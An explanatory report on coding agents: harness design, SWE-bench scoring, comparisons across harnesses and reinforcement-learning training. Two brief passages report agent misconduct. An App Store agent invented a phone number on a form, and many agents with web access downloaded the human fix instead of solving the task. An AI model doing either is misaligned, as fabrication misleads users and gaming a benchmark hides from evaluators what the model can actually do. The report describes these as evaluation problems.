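# Coding Agents: From Benchmark Scores to Open-Ended Work

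## What a coding agent is and how its work is tested

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it read, edit and execute code until the model ends the loop. The model only produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and passes the results back to the model. An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

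Language models could write code for some years before they could run it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) described Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code. Its production version ran GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool for programmers. Codex did code completion, in which the programmer typed the opening of a function and the model continued it. To measure how well it did this, Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that each gave a function's name and a description of what it should do. One problem asked for the sum of the odd numbers in even positions in a list, and Codex solved it in about 17% of attempts. The model worked only from the prompt and received no feedback on whether its code ran.

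A chat model that writes code accepts a request in ordinary language and can revise its answer when the user complains. But the user has to decide which files to paste into the conversation, copy the answer into her project, run it and bring back the error message. A coding agent does these steps itself, so it can work on a large existing codebase without someone first picking out the relevant files.

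### One bug, from report to fix

A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows what this involves. Django's code sits in a repository, which holds all of a project's files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can file an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. Grosse filed one on Django's own tracker, titled *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` marks the start of the name, the brackets list the permitted characters and `$` marks the end. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so Django accepted "alice" followed by a line break. Grosse suggested using `\A` and `\Z` instead, which match only at the very start and end of the text.

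Another contributor took up the issue and opened a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject. The request included new tests for Django's test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. A reviewer said the tests did not cover a line break at the start of a name. The contributor then checked how Django applies the pattern, found that `^` already rejected such names, and went back to `^` while keeping `\Z`. The final fix changes one line in each of two validators.

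An agent given the same report might begin by searching the repository for the word "UsernameValidator". That search is a tool call, which means that the model writes a command in an agreed format, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation. The agent then opens the file listed in the output. It might write a short script that passes "alice" followed by a line break to the validator, and confirm that Django accepts the name. It might then edit the two patterns, run the script again, run Django's existing tests for user accounts, and stop. The whole attempt, from the first instruction to the final state of the files, is called a rollout (Anthropic calls it a "trial"). A second rollout by the same agent may take different steps, and may fail even if the first succeeded.

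The agent has to search because a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called its context window. The repositories in SWE-bench, the benchmark central to most of this field's early history, average about 438,000 lines of code (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *SWE-bench*). That is far more than a context window typically holds, and the username fix changes two of those lines.

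The loop also uses many tokens. In the plain harness that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes, the model takes one action, receives the output, and takes the next. Each call resends the conversation so far, so the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that on tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens per task, which cost $1.29 and took a little under ten minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol used half as many tokens and finished in three minutes.

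### The SWE-bench format

Jimenez and colleagues saw that finished pull requests could serve as benchmark tasks. Each one comes with a description of the problem, a fix that maintainers accepted, and often a set of tests. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, leaving 2,294 tasks.

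For each task the agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix, and the text of the issue. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent has not seen:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the problem. For the username bug, such a test would offer the validator a name that ends in a line break and require a rejection.
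- Pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix and must still pass afterwards. They would catch a patch that cured the line break by turning away ordinary names as well. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these.

The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes. Such an automatic check is called a verifier. It runs the code and ignores the wording of the patch, because very different programs can do the same job. Grosse's suggested pattern and the one that Django merged differ by a character or two but accept and reject the same usernames, so tests of behaviour would pass both. Chen and colleagues had made the general argument two years earlier, when they showed that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on textual similarity to a reference solution.

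To prevent cheating, Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes any repository history from after the issue was filed, because that history contains the human solution.

Many of the original tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests required details nobody had asked for. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the resulting subset of 500 tasks, which most later scores refer to. The username bug is one of the 500, and its size is not unusual. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. Nearly half come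 from Django.

### Solve rate and pass@k

The standard score is the solve rate, the percentage of tasks the agent solves. An agent that solves 485 of the 500 Verified tasks has a solve rate of 97%.

Because rollouts vary, an agent's chance of solving a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Codex solved the HumanEval problem about odd numbers 17% of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.83¹⁰, or about 0.16, so pass@10 on that problem is about 84%.

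In practice nobody knows the true success rate, and evaluators have to estimate it from a sample. Chen and colleagues generated n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and asked how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task and three succeed. Its pass@1 is 30%. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The score for a benchmark is the average over all its problems. (Plugging the observed 30% straight into the simpler calculation gives 51%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.)

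Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure, pass@100, is useful in practice only if something can pick out a correct program from the hundred. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used the unit tests to choose among its attempts, but 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. A programmer who has no tests must rely on a method like the latter or read the candidates herself.

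Users who depend on an agent every day care more about consistency, so Anthropic recommends pass^k for them instead, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%, so a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### From 2% to the top of the scale

When Jimenez and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023, the best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By September 2026, seven models had reached 95% or more on the Verified subset in Vals AI's table, with Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%. The first of the seven solved ten more of the 500 tasks than the last. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*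 (2026) also explains that some tests reject correct fixes and that models had seen some of the answers in training.

The two figures are not fully comparable. Verified leaves out the tasks that were close to impossible, which alone roughly doubled the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, from 16% to 33.2%. Claude 2 was also not working as an agent. A keyword search chose some files, and the model read them and wrote a patch in one go, without being able to look at other files or run anything. Jimenez and colleagues found that with room for 13,000 tokens of code, where Claude 2 did best, the search found none of the files that needed changing in about 65% of cases. With room for 50,000 tokens, this still happened in about 42% of cases. But even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of the tasks, so poor search explains only part of the failure. Neither difference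 comes close to explaining the rise from 2% to 97%.

When leading models score near the maximum on a test, their scores reveal little about which model is better or what they still cannot do. For the harder *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for large codebases. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of 33 in the original SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while the weakest of the seven models scored between 32% and 34%. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, and gave partial credit, so these percentages are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often an agent would complete an ordinary request.

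### Three claims about what agents can do

"The agent passes the test", "the agent does useful work" and "the agent can handle whatever it is given" are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

Claude Opus 5's score of 97% supports the claim about a fixed test. The tasks were chosen in advance, the issue text describes what is wrong, and a verifier determines whether the agent's solution passes.

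Deployed capability is what an agent achieves in actual use, with real users, systems and standards of acceptance. One example is Anthropic's use of agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites it as work with real outputs whose main purpose was to ship fixes. A patch in such work has to satisfy the people who will maintain it, and they may object to things that no hidden test covers, as the reviewer of the username fix did when he asked about a line break at the start of a name. The same patch would have passed SWE-bench, which doesn't count any tests an agent writes, without that question coming up.

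An open-ended task leaves part of the goal unspecified, takes place in an environment that is not fixed in advance, and has no automatic check for success. Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent such a task when they told it to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The agent had to decide what to build, write and host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms, and wait for a review outside its control. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent lost track of where its credentials were and needed help once that a better agent would not have needed. It also invented a phone number for one of the forms, and the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. Whether this counts as a success depends on what the person setting the task wanted, and a single run cannot show how often an agent would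 get that far.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that fixed tests can overstate or understate how well an agent does the other two kinds of work. A task defined precisely enough to grade automatically can also be used for training, so a high score may come from practice on very similar problems. An agent may also fail a benchmark task because of a rate limit or a small budget, obstacles a person could have removed in a minute. Their App Store run cost about $1,000, which makes it too expensive to repeat the several hundred times needed to fill a leaderboard.

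The rise in scores leaves three questions to answer. The first is how the gains came about, and how much the models, their training and the harnesses around them each contributed. The second is what people still supply when an agent does well. This human scaffolding includes the goal, the specification, the tests, the access, the supervision and the review. The third is what a high coding score predicts about performance on work with a loosely defined goal and no test suite to check the result.

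## How a model, its tools and its harness work together

A rollout begins when the harness sends the model a preamble that the user never sees. It contains instructions on how to behave, a list of tools and the format for calling them. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) counted 16,600 tokens of preamble in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The user's request comes next, and the loop starts.

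### One rollout, step by step

A rollout on the Django username bug, this time with a mistake along the way, might run as follows:

1. The model searches the repository for "UsernameValidator" and gets back the matching lines, with their file names.
2. It opens the file that defines the validators. The same faulty pattern appears in two places, once for plain English letters and once for all alphabets.
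3. To reproduce the bug, the model writes a script that passes "alice" and a line break to both validators. Both accept the name.
4. The model replaces `$` with `\Z`, but only in the first validator.
5. It runs the script again, and the output contains an error: the second validator still accepts the name.
6. With that error now in the conversation, the model edits the second pattern and reruns the script. Both validators reject the name.
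7. The model runs Django's existing tests for user accounts, and they pass.
8. It writes a short summary that contains no command, and the harness ends the run.

Real rollouts follow a similar order. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) examined the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had solved. Every run began with a search or a script to reproduce the bug, and from the fifth turn on the model mostly edited code and ran it. Failed runs were longer, averaging 21 steps, while the median successful run took 12. Newer models also produce longer runs when they fail. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text in the median failed run as in the median solved one. Runs in which the model tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success.

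The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = preamble + task
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    if the call is malformed or forbidden:
        result = error message
    else:
        result = output of the tool, cut to a maximum length
    add result to history
    if history nears the context window: shorten it, or stop
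    if steps, time or money have run out: stop
```

Only the second line of the loop involves the model, but the model makes most of the visible decisions, including what to search for, whether to reproduce the bug, what to change, and when the work is done. The designers of the harness settled everything else in advance, including which tools exist, how much of a long output the model receives, what happens after a malformed command, and when to give up. They also chose how to shorten a long history, usually by compaction, which replaces it with a summary.

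### From ReAct to a bare shell

The loop goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who combined two earlier ways of using language models. In one, the model reasoned in writing before it answered but could not look anything up. In the other, it issued actions without any written reasoning. In ReAct the model alternates between the two. Formally, an agent at step t picks its next action from the context

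c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which is the list of everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far. ReAct adds "thoughts" to the permitted actions. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context and so affects later choices.

The gains were modest. On a set of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, Google's PaLM model was right 60.9% of the time with ReAct, 58.9% with actions alone and 56.3% with reasoning alone. On questions that required facts from several articles, reasoning alone did slightly better than ReAct (29.4% against 27.4%). Among the failures Yao and colleagues examined, 56% of those with reasoning alone involved invented facts or reasoning. None of the ReAct failures did, but with ReAct the model more often reasoned badly or repeated the same step. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*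 (2024) later disputed that ReAct works because it interleaves reasoning with actions. In tasks such as a text-based household game, it found no benefit from the interleaving and attributed the model's success to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task.

GPT-4 Turbo solved far more coding tasks when it worked in a loop. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, it solved 2.7% of tasks when it wrote each patch in one go, as Claude 2 had, and 11.0% in a loop with an ordinary Linux shell. Yang and colleagues raised this to 18.0% with SWE-agent, a harness whose commands they designed for a language model. They called such a set of commands, together with the format of the replies to them, an agent-computer interface.

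They had noticed that GPT-4 Turbo handled the shell badly. It struggled to change a few lines in the middle of a file, and many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, so the model got no confirmation of what it had done. SWE-agent's edit command replaces a given range of lines, shows the result, and rejects any edit that introduces a syntax error. Its search commands list at most 50 matches, and its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. All but the last five tool outputs shrink to a single line each. Yang and colleagues changed these features one at a time:

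| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved (SWE-bench Lite) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |

Three percentage points on 300 tasks is nine tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Stepping through search matches one by one, as people do in a text editor, did worse than having no search command at all, because the model looked at every match until it ran out of money or context. SWE-agent beat the plain shell by 7 points when both agents had a worked example in their prompts. Yang and colleagues give the advantage as 10.7 points in their introduction, but the shell agent in that comparison had no worked example.

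In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) fixed the order of steps in advance instead of letting the model choose them. They argued that a long series of open choices easily confused the models of the time, and that one wrong step could mislead the model in every later one. In their pipeline, the model receives a list of the repository's files and picks out those likely to contain the bug. It then narrows these down to classes and functions, and finally to the places to edit. It writes several candidate patches, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug, and the pipeline uses those tests and the project's existing ones to choose one patch. Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per task, the best result of any open-source system at the time. OpenAI used it to report its own models' coding scores.

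A fixed sequence cannot return to an earlier step, though. As *PatchPilot* (2025) points out, if every candidate patch fails validation, Agentless cannot revise its guess about where the bug is. Step 5 in the username example revisits earlier work in this way. Fixed stages remain convenient when training a model, because a developer can reward it for the patch alone. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a version of Agentless for training.

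The SWE-agent team later built *mini-swe-agent*, which drops most of SWE-agent's structure. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, with no special commands for searching or editing. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how the code finds the shell command in the model's reply, runs it, returns the output and repeats. The agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The SWE-bench team now uses it for a leaderboard that compares models rather than whole products.

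This most likely works because SWE-agent's features made up for particular weaknesses that newer models no longer have. A syntax check on edits is valuable for a model like GPT-4 Turbo, which had at least one failed edit in half of its runs. It adds little for a model whose edits rarely fail, and special commands still take up room in the preamble. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard problems using Claude Code without its file-editing tools, Claude Code without the shell, and a version of Claude Code a year older. Each time, the model came within one task of its usual result. On a larger set, the average scores of four 2026 models differed by 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. The tasks and harnesses differ from those of 2024, so the drop from 7 points to 0.2 is only a rough measure of the change. Structure can still help a weak model with a small context window. Liu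 and Han cite an experiment by Lewis in which better management of the history nearly doubled a small model's score when its window held only 20,000 tokens.

### What a growing history costs

Resending the whole history with every call soon adds up. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and 200,000 on the hundredth. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 100 × 101 / 2 = 10.1 million tokens.

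Only 200,000 of these tokens are new, and the rest are earlier tokens that the model rereads. Doubling the number of turns to 200 roughly quadruples the total, to 40.2 million tokens. The preamble adds a smaller amount, which grows in proportion to the number of turns. Over 100 turns, it adds about 1.7 million tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent.

Providers reduce the price of rereading through prompt caching. They store the computation for text the model has already processed and reuse it when the next request starts with exactly the same text. InfoQ (2026), summarizing how OpenAI's current coding agent works (also called Codex, like the 2021 model), describes caching as the key to keeping such a loop affordable. The discount varies widely. Liu and Han report that the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the normal input price for cached tokens, while the vendor of DeepSeek-V4-Flash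 charges 3.3%. In the example above, 9.9 million of the 10.1 million tokens could come from the cache. They would then cost as much in total as about 3.0 million full-price tokens at the first rate and 0.5 million at the second. A harness that rewrites old parts of the history, as SWE-agent did when it shortened earlier outputs, loses the discount on everything after the first change.

Caching does not free up space in the context window, because cached tokens take up as much room as new ones. GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens would be full after 64 such turns. Mini-SWE-agent cannot shorten its history. When Liu and Han ran it with Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, on the 45 hard tasks, 11 attempts ended because the window overflowed. Claude Code and OpenCode, which compact the history, lost at most one attempt this way. Most of the overflows came on tasks that the model also failed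 in the other two harnesses, so few of those attempts would have succeeded with more room.

### The same model in different harnesses

Some published gaps between harnesses are as large as those between generations of models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in the same format, where the model scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, lists scores for Claude Opus 4.6 that differ by 20 points or more between harnesses on a set of command-line tasks.

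But most such figures come from a single run of each pairing, and scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han cite a study that ran the same model in the same harness ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got results up to 6 points apart. The problem is worse on small tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks and found differences of up to four tasks for the same model. When it repeated one of the pairings unchanged, the result changed by two tasks.

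Liu and Han therefore used repeated runs as their yardstick. They put seven models through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models through 447 others. These are the percentages solved on the larger set, with two figures where they ran a pairing twice:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
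|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

Going from the weakest model to the strongest adds more than 20 points in every harness, while switching harnesses usually changes a model's score by 3 points or less. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the model altered the outcome of 26% of tasks, while changing the harness altered 13%, the same share as rerunning them with nothing changed.

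The clear exception is Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, which trails by 8 to 9 points. Unlike Claude Code, OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a reply hits the maximum length, and Liu and Han trace much of the gap to this small design decision. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended with a cut-off reply, 33 failed. However, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, so neither result supports a general ranking of harnesses.

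*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reaches a similar conclusion with three other models. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. The model's share is small partly because the comparison includes only three recent models.

Harnesses differ far more in token use and cost than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid three times as much per solved task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. A short preamble does not guarantee low token use. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the harness with the least text per step used the most tokens overall.

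The harness made a large difference early on. The loop alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 2.7% to 11.0%, and better commands raised it to 18.0%. Gains since then have come much more from the models, but their skill still depends partly on the harness because many models now learn from rollouts recorded inside one.

### Models that depend on the harness they were trained in

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four open models whose developers had trained them further on records of coding rollouts. Most such public records come from one harness, OpenHands. To run the same model in several harnesses, Thangarajah and colleagues built a layer that intercepts a harness's requests and sends them to a model they choose. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, and the rows marked "before" are the two starting models.

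| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (before) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (before) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score collapses in OpenCode because the model writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode cannot parse, so most of its rollouts contain no usable action.

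Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the extra training causes the dependence, because the starting models vary less across harnesses. That is true in percentage points but much less clear in proportion to the scores, since Qwen3-32B already loses 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the Nebius model loses 59%. Every trained model also beats its starting model in every harness, including those it wasn't trained in, except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode. Buyers have more reason to doubt the headline figure, which may come from the harness where the model does best.

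Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models learn different planning habits from each harness, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. As evidence, they report that a smaller Qwen model's score in Claude Code rose from 42.8% to 57.8% when it was given plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet had up to 500 turns to explore the repository before writing each plan, so it may have done much of the work of finding the bug. When they trained the same Qwen model on 576 successful rollouts from Claude Code, it gained 10.0 points there but only 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. They acknowledge that harnesses also differ in tool formats and context handling, and that they have not separated these effects from those of planning.

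### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Since a published score belongs to a model and a harness together, "Claude Opus 4.5 scores 55.4%" is incomplete without "in Claude Code", just as a lap time is incomplete without the car. Someone who wants to compare models should run them in the same harness, and preferably in two or three, because a single shared harness may favour the model that trained in it. Someone who wants to compare harnesses should keep the model fixed and repeat the test with other models. Either way, several other things have to match:

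- **Tasks and scoring.** Every agent needs the same tasks, the same tests and the same number of attempts.
- **Connection to the benchmark.** In one study that Liu and Han cite, a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.
- **Access.** When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the human fix from GitHub. They threw those runs away and cut off the network.
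- **Limits.** These include the number of steps, the time, the length of a reply, and how much reasoning the model may do before it answers.
- **The machine.** In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two harnesses pointed agents to a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. Thirteen attempts failed because the grader crashed.

The evaluator also needs enough tasks and at least one repeat run of an unchanged pairing. With 445 tasks, Liu and Han could expect to detect a true 5-point difference about four times in five. With 45 tasks, they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

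## How models are trained to carry out software tasks

Most of the gains since 2024 came from the models, which developers now train in the same kind of loop the models later work in. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text and code. This gives it broad knowledge of programming but little practice in searching a repository, running a test and correcting a wrong guess. Reinforcement learning supplies that practice. The model attempts a task, its result is given a score called the reward, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

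Software suits this method because a computer can run the program and work out the score. If a model writes a patch for the Django username bug, running the tests takes little time or computing power, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The repository is also easy to restore, so the model can attempt the same bug dozens of times from the same starting point. An essay has no test suite, so a person or another model has to judge it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, also identifies executable, deterministic feedback as the basis for rewards in this field. But it lists efficiency, security and readability among the goals that a reward has to reduce to a single number, and ordinary tests measure little of these.

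### From a repository to a training task

*SWE-World* (2026) defines a training task as a repository, the saved version the agent starts from, a description of the problem, and the tests a correct fix must pass. The reward is 1 if the agent's patch passes and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench uses the same format to evaluate agents.

Much of the work is getting old code to run, since each project needs particular versions of other software. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes how its team automated this. They collected issues with the pull requests that resolved them and filtered out the poor ones. An automated pipeline then determined how to install each project, built an environment in which it runs, and wrote code to read the test results. The pipeline compared results before and after the human fix to identify the fail-to-pass and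 pass-to-pass tests. This process produced over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

An environment that runs can still be useless for training if its task description is vague or its tests accept almost anything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes separate checks for clear descriptions and adequate tests, followed by audits in which agents trace how the verifier works and run candidate solutions. RepoFactory, the pipeline presented in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), requires at minimum that the reference solution earn full reward and the untouched starting files earn none. Of 500 candidate repositories, 169 met this condition on the first attempt, and 347 did when an agent could read the error reports and make up to three repairs.

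Developers also create synthetic tasks, which no user filed as an issue. SWE-smith (2025) planted bugs in working code. The GLM-5 team had language models draft command-line tasks and an agent build each one, along with its tests. RepoFactory removes a project's entire implementation and has the agent rebuild it from a written specification. The median project has 26 source files and about 4,200 lines of code, far more than an agent has to write for a typical SWE-bench task.

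### How a group of rollouts changes the model

Many open systems turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several rollouts of the same task, and GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group. For rollout i in a group of G, the comparison gives a number called the advantage:

advantage_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

Here R_i is the reward of rollout i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

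Suppose the model attempts the username bug eight times, and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are:

- for each of the two passes, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for each of the six failures, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the six failed ones. It excludes tool output, since the model didn't write it. It also limits how far any token's probability can move before new rollouts arrive. In GLM-5's reasoning training, the limits are 0.8 and 1.28 times the old probability. If a token in a successful rollout had a probability of 10%, the update stops raising it at 12.8%.

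If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so in practice software adds a tiny number to the denominator or skips the group.) The same happens if all eight fail. Either way, the model has spent eight rollouts and learned nothing. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, which gives:

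| Model's success rate on the task | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A task that the model solves 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one that it solves 5% of the time, so tasks have to get harder as the model improves. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, measured how hard each task was for the starting version of the model before training the agent.

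For a fixed number of rollouts per update, larger groups waste fewer tasks but leave room for fewer of them. Nemotron 3.5 used 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each per update, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 16 tasks with 64 rollouts each, so both total 1,024. If the model solved every task 5% of the time, about 36 of the 64 groups of 16 would contain both a pass and a failure, compared with about 15 of the 16 groups of 64. The larger groups would also estimate each task's average reward more accurately.

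Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare results. A single pass among eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65, while each pass in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. For its coding and search agents, the GLM-5 team dropped the division and only subtracted the mean, which reduces these values to 0.875 and 0.5.

### What long rollouts add

A coding rollout may contain a hundred actions, but the reward arrives only at the end, and every action gets the same advantage. In an attempt at the username bug, the model might find the right file, reproduce the error and correct the first validator, but miss the second. The attempt fails, and the update discourages the good search along with the oversight. This partly evens out over many rollouts, because good searches occur more often in attempts that pass. But it takes a lot of rollouts to separate useful steps from steps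 that made no difference.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) get a more direct signal by returning to a few decision points. At each one, they restore the environment to its state at that point, have the model take a different action, and let it continue to the end. If the original attempt failed and the alternative passed, the original action gets an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. If both failed, it gets 0. No human has to label the steps, but every branch takes more computation. A single branch may also succeed or fail by luck, since the model's later actions vary too.

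Long rollouts also finish at very different times. Nemotron 3.5 allows up to two hours for each, and if every update waited for the slowest, much of the hardware would sit idle. The GLM-5 team put generation and training on separate processors, so the model keeps producing rollouts and an update starts as soon as enough have finished. A long rollout may therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, and the team discards rollouts whose earliest version is too out of date. They also remove attempts in which the sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent works) crashed, because counting a crash as a failure would teach the model to avoid whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

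The largest open systems run these environments on a very large scale. codepointer's blog post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, which discusses the technical report for Moonshot's open model, gives a total of 51 million sandboxes for training and evaluation. A sandbox can be idle about 98% of the time while the model produces text, so Moonshot pauses it during those periods. Saving its state takes 133 milliseconds and resuming takes 49. The same mechanism lets a grader test a copy of the finished work without altering the original. *SWE-World* replaces the sandbox with trained models that predict what each command would print and whether the final tests would pass. This reduces the infrastructure needed, but any errors in those predictions become errors in the reward.

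Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to start from, because a model that always fails gets no signal. Developers therefore usually begin with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded rollouts, often successful ones by a stronger model. The GLM-5 team kept mistakes in these records but excluded them from the training objective, so the model learns to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

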